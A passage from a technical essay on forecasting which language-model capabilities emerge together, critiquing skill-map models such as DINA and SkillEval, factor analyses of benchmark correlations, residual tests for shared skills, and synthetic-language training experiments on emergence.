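(log-likelihood with a 1 − log-likelihood with a 0) + log(*r* / (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the probability of a 1 before looking at the answers. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.9 where the first guess had a 1 and to 0.1 where it had a 0. The second term is then 2.2 in favour of the first guess. The first term is a sum over all the language models, so with 2,765 of them an average difference of 0.0008 each is enough to cancel the second. At this scale the clusters put up little resistance, and even a slight misfit can add a skill. One likely source of misfit is general ability. DINA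 allows only two success rates per item, so if stronger language models do better within each group, an extra skill that tracks overall strength will improve the fit.

In simulations with 30 skills, 1,000 items, 3,000 test-takers, and slip and guess rates of 30%, the method recovered nearly the whole map but only 61% of the complete skill profiles. With 2,000 items, it recovered 94% of the profiles. But the simulated answers came from DINA itself, and half of the simulated items needed only one skill. The proof that the method converges on the right map also assumes that every possible skill profile occurs among the test-takers. Twenty-eight skills allow about 268 million profiles, so 2,765 language models cannot cover them all.

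On the real benchmark, many of the revisions make sense:

| Problem | First guess | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Add three powers of *i* | Nonlinear roots and complex numbers | Unchanged |
| Find the shortest distance from the origin to a parabola | Range of functions | Added: solving equations |
| Two quadratics share a root; find *a* + *b* | Complex numbers and roots | Replaced by: solving equations, range of functions |

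In the last case the solution mentions *r*³ = 1, which probably explains the first guess, but the work consists mostly of manipulating equations.

Other revisions are harder to defend. The algorithm added "game theory with integers" to two problems about sums. Liu and colleagues interpret the addition as strategic reasoning in the problem about summing all pairs from a set, but call it noise in the one about summing the odd numbers between 500 and 700. If people explain or dismiss an added skill only after seeing it, their explanation is weak evidence that the skill is real. A better test would have people predict the additions.

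The fitted guess rate averaged 15%. More surprisingly, a language model with every required skill got the typical item right only about half the time. Either the 28 skills are too broad or these problems require something the map omits. The low success rate makes shared skills much harder to detect. Lowering the success rate from 90% to 50% and raising the guess rate from 10% to 15% reduces the observed correlation between tasks A and B from 0.19 to 0.04.

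Liu and colleagues also found that language models' average mastery across the 28 skills closely matched their overall accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96. They take this as support for the estimates. The correlation shows that the averages are sensible, but it isn't evidence for 28 separate skills, because a single ability score would match accuracy at least as well.

### Comparing a skill map with simpler models

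A better test is to predict answers that were not used to fit the model. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the scale used here, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

Kuang and colleagues report an AUC of 98.7 for FinCDM, but they calculated it by reconstructing the same answers they had used to fit the model. A flexible enough model can score highly on that test even if its map is wrong. Their more detailed check has the same problem. FinCDM classified two concepts as not mastered by Claude 3.5, which had answered all six questions on them wrongly, but those six answers were also used to fit FinCDM. Mastery estimates and accuracy can also disagree. FinCDM estimated that GLM-4 had mastered 40 of the 70 concepts with 63% accuracy, and that a version of Doubao 1.5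 Pro had mastered 34 with 84% accuracy. Three questions per concept provide little evidence for resolving such disagreements.

SkillEval provides much better evidence. Arda and colleagues used about 36 million answers from 3,811 language models. They represent mastery of each skill as a number between 0 and 1, and a small neural network uses the relevant skills to predict the chance of success. More mastery can never lower that prediction, but the network does not have to assume DINA's rule or any other for how skills combine. On one BBH item that needed two skills, language models with both were right 74% of the time, and those with only one were right 22% or 33% of the time, depending on which one they had. On an IFEval item, one of the two skills was enough, and language models with it were right 97% of the time.

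Arda and colleagues compared SkillEval with a one-ability model and with IRTNet, a neural model that represents each language model with hundreds of unnamed dimensions.

| Model | AUC, items seen in training | AUC, unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 86.2 | No prediction possible |
| SkillEval, 100 named skills | 81.7 | 72.2 |
| IRTNet, 1,024 unnamed dimensions | 81.7 | 75.4 |

The first column compares models that differ in both the number of skills and the information they have about each item, so it doesn't show that one ability explains the answers better than 100 skills. The one-ability model estimates each item's difficulty, and how sharply the item separates strong language models from weak ones, directly from thousands of answers. SkillEval has to infer both from the text of the question, which is why it can handle new items. A test of the skills alone would have to give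 both models the same information about each item.

Another of SkillEval's experiments comes close to doing this. Arda and colleagues trained the network on 3,048 language models and then profiled 200 others. Before seeing any answers from the new models, they gave them all the same average profile, and the AUC on unseen items was 68.2. It rose only to 69.3 after they had estimated each model's own profile from all 7,618 available answers. They calculated the AUC within each language model, so differences in overall strength did not count. The network's predictions of which items a model would get right therefore depended almost entirely on which items are hard for all models. The individual profiles did improve predictions of benchmark scores, reducing the average error from 9.5 to 4.2 percentage points, though profiles based on a few broad abilities might have reduced it by about as much.

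Statistical controls support this reading. For the 41 skills with at least ten test items, Arda and colleagues tested whether language models with higher estimated mastery of a skill did better on unseen items for that skill. When they held overall accuracy constant, the correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled which items belonged to which skill. When they held accuracy on each of the five benchmarks constant, it was 0.135, compared with about zero for the shuffled map. So the skills carry some information that benchmark scores do not. But when they held constant the accuracy on each of the 38 subtasks that make up the benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.021. Forecasting joint emergence requires skills that cut across subtasks, and SkillEval's data provide almost no evidence that its skills do.

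The estimates are at least reproducible. When Arda and colleagues retrained SkillEval with different random seeds, the mastery estimates for a skill correlated at 0.96 on average, whereas IRTNet's dimensions correlated at 0.43 at best, even after being rotated into alignment. This is an advantage, because nobody can interpret a dimension that changes with every run. However, all the retrained versions of SkillEval used the same map. The 0.96 correlation shows that the map closely determines the estimates, but a wrong map used in every run would produce a correlation just as high.

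The fit also doesn't show how many skills there are. Arda and colleagues tried seven cluster counts between 50 and 500, and the AUC on unseen items stayed between 71.6 and 72.1. They chose 100 mainly to keep the skills interpretable. The choice matters a great deal for a forecast because two tasks that share a skill in a map with 50 columns may share none in a map with 500.

Zhang and colleagues tested 41 language models and obtained higher figures, with an AUC of 80 to 89 for unseen items from the same mathematics benchmark, 77 to 86 for items from a different one, and 77 to 79 in physics, chemistry and computer science. They report that a model with one ability per test-taker scored exactly 50. That score was inevitable because they gave every unseen item the same default difficulty, so the model had to predict the same chance of success on all of them for a given test-taker. The skill-based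 model could still predict different chances for different items, because their rows in the map differed. Its higher score may only reflect that calculus is harder than arithmetic for most language models. A fairer baseline would give every language model the same average profile, as in SkillEval's experiment.

Their results are more informative about how many items a skill needs. Of the 35 mathematical abilities, 18 had estimates that correlated strongly (above 0.7) with accuracy on the relevant items in at least two of three benchmarks. The abilities with weak correlations all had fewer than ten items. For 14 of the 19 abilities with enough items in every benchmark, estimates from different benchmarks also agreed at least moderately. A strong general ability would produce some of that agreement too, and checking for this requires factor analysis or a similar method.

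Predictive accuracy alone cannot show that the named skills exist. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted full benchmark scores from 5% of the questions. A form of regression that does not model skills or abilities was generally more accurate than established methods built on ability models.

### Predicting a new kind of task

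Forecasts of which capabilities will emerge together often concern tasks unlike those in the data. Arda and colleagues tested this case by leaving MuSR and IFEval out of training altogether. The AUC on those two benchmarks was 46.9, slightly worse than guessing.

The failure was uneven across benchmarks. On MuSR, whose skills overlap heavily with BBH's, using the predictions to pick the language model most likely to answer each question gave 47.0% correct, about the same as always using the strongest language model (46.7%). On IFEval it gave 41.0%, compared with 43.7% for a random choice and 73.1% for the strongest language model. Fifteen of the 100 skills had no items left in training, but that can't fully explain the failure, because only 23% of IFEval's items involved any of those skills and the rest needed only skills that the network had supposedly measured.

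*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports an AUC of 75 for predictions on withheld benchmarks, using ratings of how much each task demands. But a shared label in SkillEval's map is not yet a good reason to expect success on one benchmark to carry over to another.

### When one skill usually accompanies another

Arda and colleagues also looked for patterns that might point to prerequisites among skills. They counted a language model as having mastered a skill if SkillEval predicted that it would get more than half of the skill's items right. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials. Those 52 were less than a third of the 167 models that had mastered the divisibility rules.

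They drew a link from the more common skill to the rarer one whenever the two percentages differed by more than 30 points and the association was strong. Removing redundant links left 304, which connected 86 of the 100 skills.

A single general ability would produce the same links even if no skill were a prerequisite for another, so the link from divisibility to dice doesn't show that a model must learn divisibility first. If skills differed only in difficulty, nearly every language model that could do the harder of two skills could also do the easier one, and many could do only the easier one. Arda and colleagues checked the links against chance by shuffling each skill's mastery labels among the language models. They found at most 51 links in any shuffle, against 1,031 in the real data before pruning. This rules out coincidence, but shuffling also removes the effect of general ability, so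 the test doesn't show whether the links reflect prerequisites or only differences in difficulty.

The individual links are also fragile. Only 29 appeared at all three mastery cut-offs that Arda and colleagues tried (40%, 50% and 60%). When they repeated the analysis separately for the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, any two families shared between 9% and 31% of their links. Arda and colleagues do not claim that the links are causal, and suggest testing this by training language models on specific skills. Another way to test it is to track the order in which skills appear during training runs.

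### The next model is not a random draw

*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) ranks prediction problems by difficulty. It considers filling gaps in a table of answers largely solved, predicting the difficulty of unattempted items feasible in some areas, and predicting the answers of an unobserved test-taker still at the frontier of research. SkillEval's main test on unseen items is a problem of the second kind, because all 3,811 language models in the test also appeared in the training data. Forecasting which skills the next model will gain is a problem of the third kind, and it is harder still because the next model will probably be stronger than any in the data.

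The number of language models in these studies is also misleading, because many are variants of a few base models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, compared five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model. The versions' right and wrong answers correlated at 0.90 across two benchmarks, with correlations of 0.94 on MMLU's exam questions and 0.40 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Some of the correlation reflects questions that are easy or hard for all models, but on MMLU in particular, a fifth version adds very little information beyond the first four.

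If a random split puts related language models in both the training and test data, predicting a test model's scores can amount to copying those of its relatives. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a method that used lineage predicted overall leaderboard performance among descendants of a common base model with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for a standard neural method. Lineage helps in choosing between fine-tuned versions, but it helps much less with a new base model, whose nearest relatives are more distant.

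The mixture of variants can distort even simple averages. In Liu and colleagues' data, models descended from Llama 2 averaged 28.5% on the hard mathematics problems, while those descended from the newer Llama 3 series averaged between 12% and 16%. The gap probably reflects which versions people chose to submit rather than a decline in the base models.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes tests that predicted a model's performance from a set of reference models. Removing the strongest references hurt the predictions far more than removing the weakest, especially when the model being predicted was better than most of those that remained. Forecasters always face this problem, because they are predicting models that are better than most of their references. Liu and colleagues' data also lack the hardest problems, because they removed every problem that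 fewer than 5% of language models had solved. Those problems are of little use for measuring which models have which skills today, but forecasters would most like to predict when models will start to solve them.

### A checklist of fit tests

The first four tests concern the map and the items, and the rest concern prediction.

1. Remove faulty items. Truong and colleagues report errors in about 8.8% of GSM8K's items, including one that marked "$7.00" wrong and "$7" right. Removing them moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second among eleven language models. In a skill-attribute model, a faulty item can look like a missing skill.
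2. For each skill, count the items that need it and the items that need nothing else. Gu and Xu's conditions set the minimum for DINA, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest at least ten items per skill in practice.
3. Have people list the skills an item needs before they see the map. Approving existing labels will not reveal omissions.
4. Rebuild the map with another prompt, labeller or number of skills, and see whether the tasks in the forecast still share a skill. Retraining on the same map is no substitute.
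5. Compare the skill-attribute model with a one-ability model on the same withheld answers, giving both the same information about item difficulty.
6. Give every language model the same average profile. If the AUC within each language model barely falls, the individual profiles are contributing little.
7. Shuffle the skills among items within each benchmark and refit. The real map should do clearly better.
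8. Check pairs of items directly. For items that share a skill, compare the number of language models that solved both with the number the model predicts. A high average AUC can hide errors in exactly these joint predictions.
9. Withhold whole tasks and whole language models together. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a workable design, with 20 random divisions into 55 training models and 10 test models, and some tasks that the test models never attempt during fitting.
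10. Replace the random division with one by family, and then with one by date or strength, so that the model has to predict newer and better language models from older and weaker ones. Of all these tests, this is the closest to the actual forecast.

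## Separating shared skills from general ability

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how its benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

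A correlation of 0.7 between two tasks is weak evidence that they share a particular skill, because an ordinary pair of benchmarks correlates about that strongly. If one general ability explains these correlations, a task-to-skill map adds little to a forecast. Each task would emerge when general ability reached the level it requires, and two tasks would emerge together only if they were about equally hard. SkillEval's comparison with a one-ability model couldn't show whether a single ability is enough, because the two had different information about the items. Factor analysis estimates how much of the correlation a single ability can account for.

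### How factor analysis works

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each language model and a column for each benchmark, and rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The simplest factor model then treats each score as

score = λ × g + u

- g is the language model's general ability, or general factor.
- λ (lambda) is the benchmark's loading, which is the correlation between the benchmark and g.
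- u is everything specific to the benchmark, including noise.

A benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variance that g explains. If the specific parts of different benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation between any two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should then have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

Analysts cannot observe the loadings directly, so they infer them from the correlations between benchmarks. If three benchmarks correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the square of the largest loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so that loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two. Testing the model takes at least four benchmarks, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. A fourth benchmark with a loading of 0.6 should correlate with the others at 0.54,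 0.48 and 0.42. If the last correlation is 0.60 instead, one general ability cannot explain that pair, and the analyst either adds a second factor or allows the specific parts of the two benchmarks to correlate. With dozens of benchmarks, software finds the loadings that best fit all the correlations at once.

A model with several factors has no single solution, because the analyst can rotate the factors, like the axes of a graph, without changing the correlations the model predicts. People then name each factor after the benchmarks that load most heavily on it.

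### From three factors to one, and to eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 language models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks. It found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum, which is unsurprising with barely more models than tasks. But a second, Bayesian analysis gave a similar grouping. The language-modelling factor may partly reflect how the tasks were scored, because three of its four main tasks measured how well a model predicts text, while most of the other tasks asked for answers.

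Finding three factors does not rule out a general factor underlying them. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. Applying the three-benchmark formula to the three factors gives loadings on a general factor of about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.5 for reasoning and 0.4 for language modelling, so comprehension would be almost identical to the general factor. This is only suggestive, because with 29 models the margins of error are wide.

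In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a larger sample of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates from an initial 3,862. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. A statistical model with the four narrower abilities they expected beneath the general one produced negative variances, which are impossible. The version that fit the data had a general factor explaining 65.6% of the variance, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and three pairs of tests whose scores were more closely correlated than those factors could explain.

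Recent studies with newer benchmarks still find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard expert questions. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, loaded at 0.93. The general factor alone therefore predicts a correlation of 0.87 between GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, the product of their loadings, without assuming that they share a more specific skill.

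By contrast, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, with names such as "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". Some of the groupings were unexpected. MATH loaded on the same factor as a test of judging whether summaries are faithful, and Maimon and colleagues suggest that both require exactness. Two question-answering tests, GPQA and TriviaQA, loaded on different factors. These groupings are useful suggestions for a task-to-skill map because they cut across subject and format.

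*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison. The researchers fitted six possible structures to the answers that more than 4,000 models gave to individual items in the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard. They preferred a structure with a general factor and a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark. Its AUC on withheld answers was 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone. A structure with only the six uncorrelated benchmark factors also scored 0.95, but it cannot explain why the benchmarks correlate.

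The result is only limited evidence that the benchmark factors represent skills. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled which items belonged to which benchmark, the more flexible structures still fitted well. They also found leftover correlations between items from different benchmarks under every structure. Neither general ability nor the benchmark labels explain these correlations, which could come from a skill that several benchmarks share or from incidental similarities in format or scoring.

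### Why the number of factors differs

| Study | Data | How they chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Balance of fit and simplicity | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Comparison with random data, then revision to improve fit | A general factor and one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Size of each factor and total variance explained | Eight uncorrelated factors |
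| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Comparison with random data | One factor |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, items from six benchmarks | Comparison of six preset structures | A general factor and six benchmark factors |

The number of factors kept depends heavily on the stopping rule. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor that explains more variance than one average benchmark, along with a target of 85% of the total variance. On a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, Kaiser's rule would keep more than a dozen factors. Parallel analysis usually keeps fewer, because it keeps only factors larger than those that random data would produce in a table of the same size.

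Maimon and colleagues also required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, so general ability can't appear as a correlation between them and has to be part of one or more of the factors. Burnell and colleagues allowed correlations, so a general factor still shows up in the correlations among their three factors. Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that eight is a compromise rather than the only correct number.

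The choice of tests matters just as much. A skill that only one benchmark measures cannot form a factor, because factors come from correlations between benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual puzzles based on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a pattern. The models' scores hardly correlated with their averages on standard benchmarks (0.09). The open model Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 49%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 40% and GPT-5 at 28%. If the ten benchmarks behind the 75% figure had included several puzzles like these, a second factor might well have appeared.

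The visual puzzles did correlate with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, at 0.87. This may reflect a shared skill that general ability misses, but the correlation is based on six models and depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro. Recalculated from the published scores without that model, it falls to about 0.65.

Forecasters are therefore better off asking whether two particular tasks have more in common than general ability predicts, rather than arguing about the number of factors. The first question is narrower, and they can answer it more directly from the data.

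### The residual test

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.80, and their loadings on the general factor are 0.85 and 0.90. The general factor alone predicts a correlation of 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, which is 0.035 lower than the observed correlation.

To judge whether that is large, compare it with the variation that general ability leaves unexplained. This is 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775 for one benchmark and 1 − 0.90² = 0.19 for the other. The partial correlation, meaning the correlation between language models of equal general ability, is

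0.035 / √(0.2775 × 0.19) ≈ 0.15

The correlation shrinks from 0.80, which looked like strong evidence of a shared skill, to 0.15, which is a weak association. Distinguishing 0.15 from zero would take about 170 independent language models.

The partial correlation is also very sensitive to the loadings. It would be 0.04 if the 0.85 loading were 0.88, and 0.25 if that loading were 0.82. When the analysis covers only a few benchmarks, a skill shared by two of them can raise both loadings and be counted as part of the general factor. It is safer to estimate the general factor from other benchmarks and then measure how each of the two loads on it.

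Two of Ilić and Gignac's pairs of tests clearly correlate more strongly than the general factor predicts. Their tests on European and US history correlated at 0.97. No test in the study had a loading above 0.96, so the general factor predicts a correlation of at most 0.92, and the partial correlation is at least 0.6. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which asks for the word that completes a sentence. By the same reasoning, their partial correlation is at least 0.36. Ilić and Gignac had assigned these two tests to different abilities, so their classification did not reflect this link.

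Passing the test does not show what links two benchmarks. The history tests share a subject, but also a question format and a source. In both WinoGrande and HellaSwag, models complete everyday text, so similar training data could help with both. So the controls for format and training exposure are still needed after removing general ability.

Epoch AI's median correlations, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, allow a rough version of the test for whole categories. If every benchmark loaded equally on the general factor, and the correlation between categories came only from that factor, the partial correlation within a category would be (0.79 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.34. Under these assumptions, two coding benchmarks share something beyond general ability, but much less than the raw correlation of 0.79 suggests.

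### What one capability score leaves unexplained

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each language model a single score. The predicted result on a benchmark is

σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A language model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is a one-ability model applied to whole benchmarks rather than individual items.

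Ho and colleagues summarized each model's capabilities with one number, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They say that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, but it explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models showed the reverse.

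Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for structure beyond general capability using principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis but doesn't separate out the variation specific to each benchmark. The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on the main benchmarks. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long project, and negative weights on video, visual prediction and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

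That second component may reflect a skill that computer use and long projects share, but it could equally come from Anthropic choosing to train for both, which is the explanation Epoch AI leans towards. If Epoch AI is right, the two capabilities will advance together for as long as Anthropic funds both, and the link is little help in forecasting models from a developer with other priorities. The method also filled gaps in the table using the scores of similar models, which can make models look more alike than they are.

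An extension of the index estimates four abilities instead of one, but the available scores alone were not enough to identify them. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits found different sets of abilities. The fits agreed only after the researchers assumed that more expert groups of humans are at least as able as less expert ones, and that each new model in a series tends to improve on the last. The resulting axes were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering benchmarks, though the last looks more like a group of tests from the same period than a skill.

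Scoring each subject on its own index doesn't separate shared skills from general ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scores models on mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but scales the results so that each subject rises at the same overall pace as the general index. This scaling guarantees that the subjects' scores climb together, so the fact that they do isn't evidence that capabilities emerge together. A sudden jump by one model in two subjects would be more informative.

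### Two readings of a strong general factor

The general factor may reflect scale and training data. Larger models trained on more text do better at most tasks, so any sample of small and large models will show a general factor. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose reliably with the number of parameters, while the benchmark-specific factors hardly rose, except the one for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

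Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is often little more than a proxy for model size. Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities determine the scores, allowing for measurement error. After adjusting for complexity, it fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. In Ilić and Gignac's data, however, the number of parameters correlated with general ability at 0.54, which accounts for only about 29% of its variance. The quantity and quality of training data may account for much of the rest.

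The other reading needs no general ability at all. Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, argued from 1916 onwards that a general factor in human test scores could arise from many small abilities that tests happen to share. Suppose there are a very large number of independent skills, and each test draws on a random sample of them. If one test uses a share *p* of the skills and another uses a share *q*, they have about *p* × *q* of the skills in common. If each score is the sum of the skills involved, the two tests correlate at

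√(*p* × *q*) = √*p* × √*q*

Under Thomson's account, the correlation between two tests is a product of two loadings, just as it would be with a single general factor. Correlations alone therefore can't distinguish his account from a real general ability.

In Thomson's model, the loadings of 0.85 and 0.90 mean that the two benchmarks use 72% and 81% of all the skills. If each used a random selection, they would be expected to share 58.5% of all the skills. The observed correlation of 0.80 implies that they share 61.2%, so the residual correlation reflects slightly more overlap than expected by chance.

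Thomson's account explains the general factor by shared skills, but this gives only limited support for forecasting with skill maps. Suppose that each task needs all its skills, as under DINA, and that skills arrive in random order. With 61.2% of their skills in common, the two tasks would share their last missing skill 66% of the time. With only the overlap expected by chance, they would share it 62% of the time. Performance on many pairs of tasks would jump at the same time, but mapping this pair would improve the forecast by only four percentage points. A map becomes valuable when some pairs overlap far more than others, and in that case a single factor should fit the correlations badly.

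### Telling the readings apart

Comparing models of the same size, trained on similar data, would help show what causes the general factor. Most of the correlation between tasks should disappear in such a group if scale and data cause it, but much should remain if overlapping skills do, because the models would still differ in which small skills they had acquired. Kearns's result supports scale as the cause, but parameter count is a crude control because two models of equal size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training.

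Narrow tests are another way to compare the two explanations. On Thomson's account, a test that uses few skills should have a low loading, and two narrow tests with no skills in common should hardly correlate. If scale improves every ability, narrow tests should correlate too, once they have enough items to be reliable. Scores on the visual puzzles barely tracked general performance, which fits Thomson's account better. But ten models are too few to settle the question, and trouble reading images could also explain the result. Epoch AI proposes a similar check using an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for. However, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

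Further training also provides some evidence. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, but slightly lower on the general factor. At least one capability can therefore improve without the rest. However, they compared models that people had chosen to publish, so other differences between the models may have contributed. Training the same model on one narrow skill and recording which other tasks improve would be a much stronger test. Thomson's account predicts gains only on tasks that use the skill.

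### Traps in the data

Pooling models with different release dates can make unrelated benchmarks appear to share a general factor. For example, two benchmarks might be uncorrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. If the average score on both rises by 30 points the next year, pooling equal numbers of models from the two years gives a correlation of 0.69. This correlation reflects general progress rather than a link between the two benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Calculating correlations within narrow periods, or removing the trend first, corrects for this.

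Release dates can also affect which benchmarks group together when some scores are missing. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* describes an attempt to group 50 benchmarks by which models did well on them. The first version filled in each missing score with an average, and the benchmarks ended up grouped by release date. Comparing each pair of benchmarks using only models that had taken both gave better groups. But one group still contained advanced mathematics, visual puzzles and long software tasks, which seemed to have little in common except that they were recent and too hard for older models.

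That group shows the problem with very easy and very hard benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that when scores are close to 0% or 100%, models of widely varying capability get nearly the same score. Two saturated benchmarks may hardly correlate even if they require identical skills, while two very hard ones may correlate strongly just because the same few new models score above zero on both. For its subject indices, Epoch AI requires each model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the subject. A forecaster could apply the same limits to both tasks in a residual test.

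A residual test is also weaker when many of the models are variants of the same base models. If 591 models belonged to families of 12, and scores within a family correlated at 0.9, they would give only as much information about a correlation as about 60 independent models, far fewer than the 170 needed to detect a partial correlation of 0.15. Ilić and Gignac obtained similar results from samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. This is reassuring about the general factor but less so about small residuals, because even for the smallest sample they relied on differences in models' names and sizes to decide which were distinct. Leaving out one whole family at a time is a better check.

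Finally, loadings estimated on one generation of models may not hold for the next. Human abilities shift slowly over decades, but Kearns notes that the set of available language models is far more volatile, and that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests.

The range of ability in the sample can change the correlations between benchmarks even if general ability's relationship to each benchmark stays the same. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were more than 1 unit apart, so general ability varies much less among leading models than in the whole sample. In the worked example, suppose the spread of general ability is halved and the variation specific to each benchmark stays the same. The loadings would fall from 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.63 and 0.72, and the correlation from 0.80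 to 0.53, but the partial correlation would still be 0.15.

This makes the partial correlation better than the raw correlation for forecasting the next generation of models. An analyst can test whether it carries over by estimating the loadings and residuals from models released before a certain date, then checking whether the same pairs of benchmarks have correlated residuals among models released afterwards.

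## Checking whether tasks with shared structure improve together in training

Scores from finished models can show that two tasks have more in common than general ability predicts, but not why. Training runs allow a stronger test. If a model lacks only one skill needed for several tasks, it should improve at all of them when it learns that skill. If researchers then make the skill slower to learn, those tasks should all improve later, while tasks that don't need it improve on the usual schedule. The delay is stronger evidence than the joint improvement, because general progress can also make tasks improve together but wouldn't explain why only those tasks were delayed.

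Running this test properly requires knowing what structure the training data contain, so the best evidence comes from small models trained on artificial data.

### A language with known rules

Lubana and colleagues tested their definition of emergence on an artificial language with a grammar and type constraints. The grammar sets the order of the parts of speech. The type constraints determine which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. Relative type constraints determine which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and descriptive ones determine which descriptions fit which things. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes.

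The researchers trained a GPT-style network on three tasks. In 80% of the examples it wrote any valid sentence, in 10% it put scrambled words back in order, and in 10% it wrote a sentence containing given words. They generated new examples throughout training, so examples rarely repeated.

| Training step | Structure learned | What else improved |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | Grammar | The share of scrambled words put in the right place began to rise |
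| About 1,000 | Relative constraints | Soon afterwards, unscrambling and writing with given words both jumped |
| About 10,000 | Descriptive constraints | After a short delay, both tasks began to improve on sentences with descriptions |

Two tasks with different instructions improved suddenly at nearly the same point, about step 1,000, and the gains came mainly from sentences that needed only the grammar and the relative constraints. This is close to what a forecaster of joint emergence would hope to see. Sentences that also needed descriptive knowledge improved later, as DINA would predict.

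The network learned both tasks slightly after it learned the structure they depended on. Lubana and colleagues suggest that it still had to learn how to unscramble a sentence using the rules it now knew. Unscrambling would therefore need its own column in a task-to-skill map. The network learned this skill quickly here, but if it had been hard to learn, the two tasks could have emerged far apart despite sharing the same structure.

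The best evidence comes from changing the language. When the researchers added more descriptive properties to it, the network took longer to learn both the descriptive constraints and how to unscramble descriptive sentences. The timing of the grammar, the relative constraints and the unscrambling of relative sentences hardly changed, though a general slowdown would have delayed them too.

### How percolation predicts the delay

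Percolation theory studies how random links join separate points into one large network. Lubana and colleagues treat each entity and each property as a point, and link two points when the training data contain that pair. Suppose the data include sentences in which a man walks, a man is stoic and a lawyer walks. The man and the lawyer are linked through walking, so the model can infer that a lawyer may be stoic without having seen that pair in training. A telephone that rings has no link to any of these, so the model has no basis for inferring whether it can walk.

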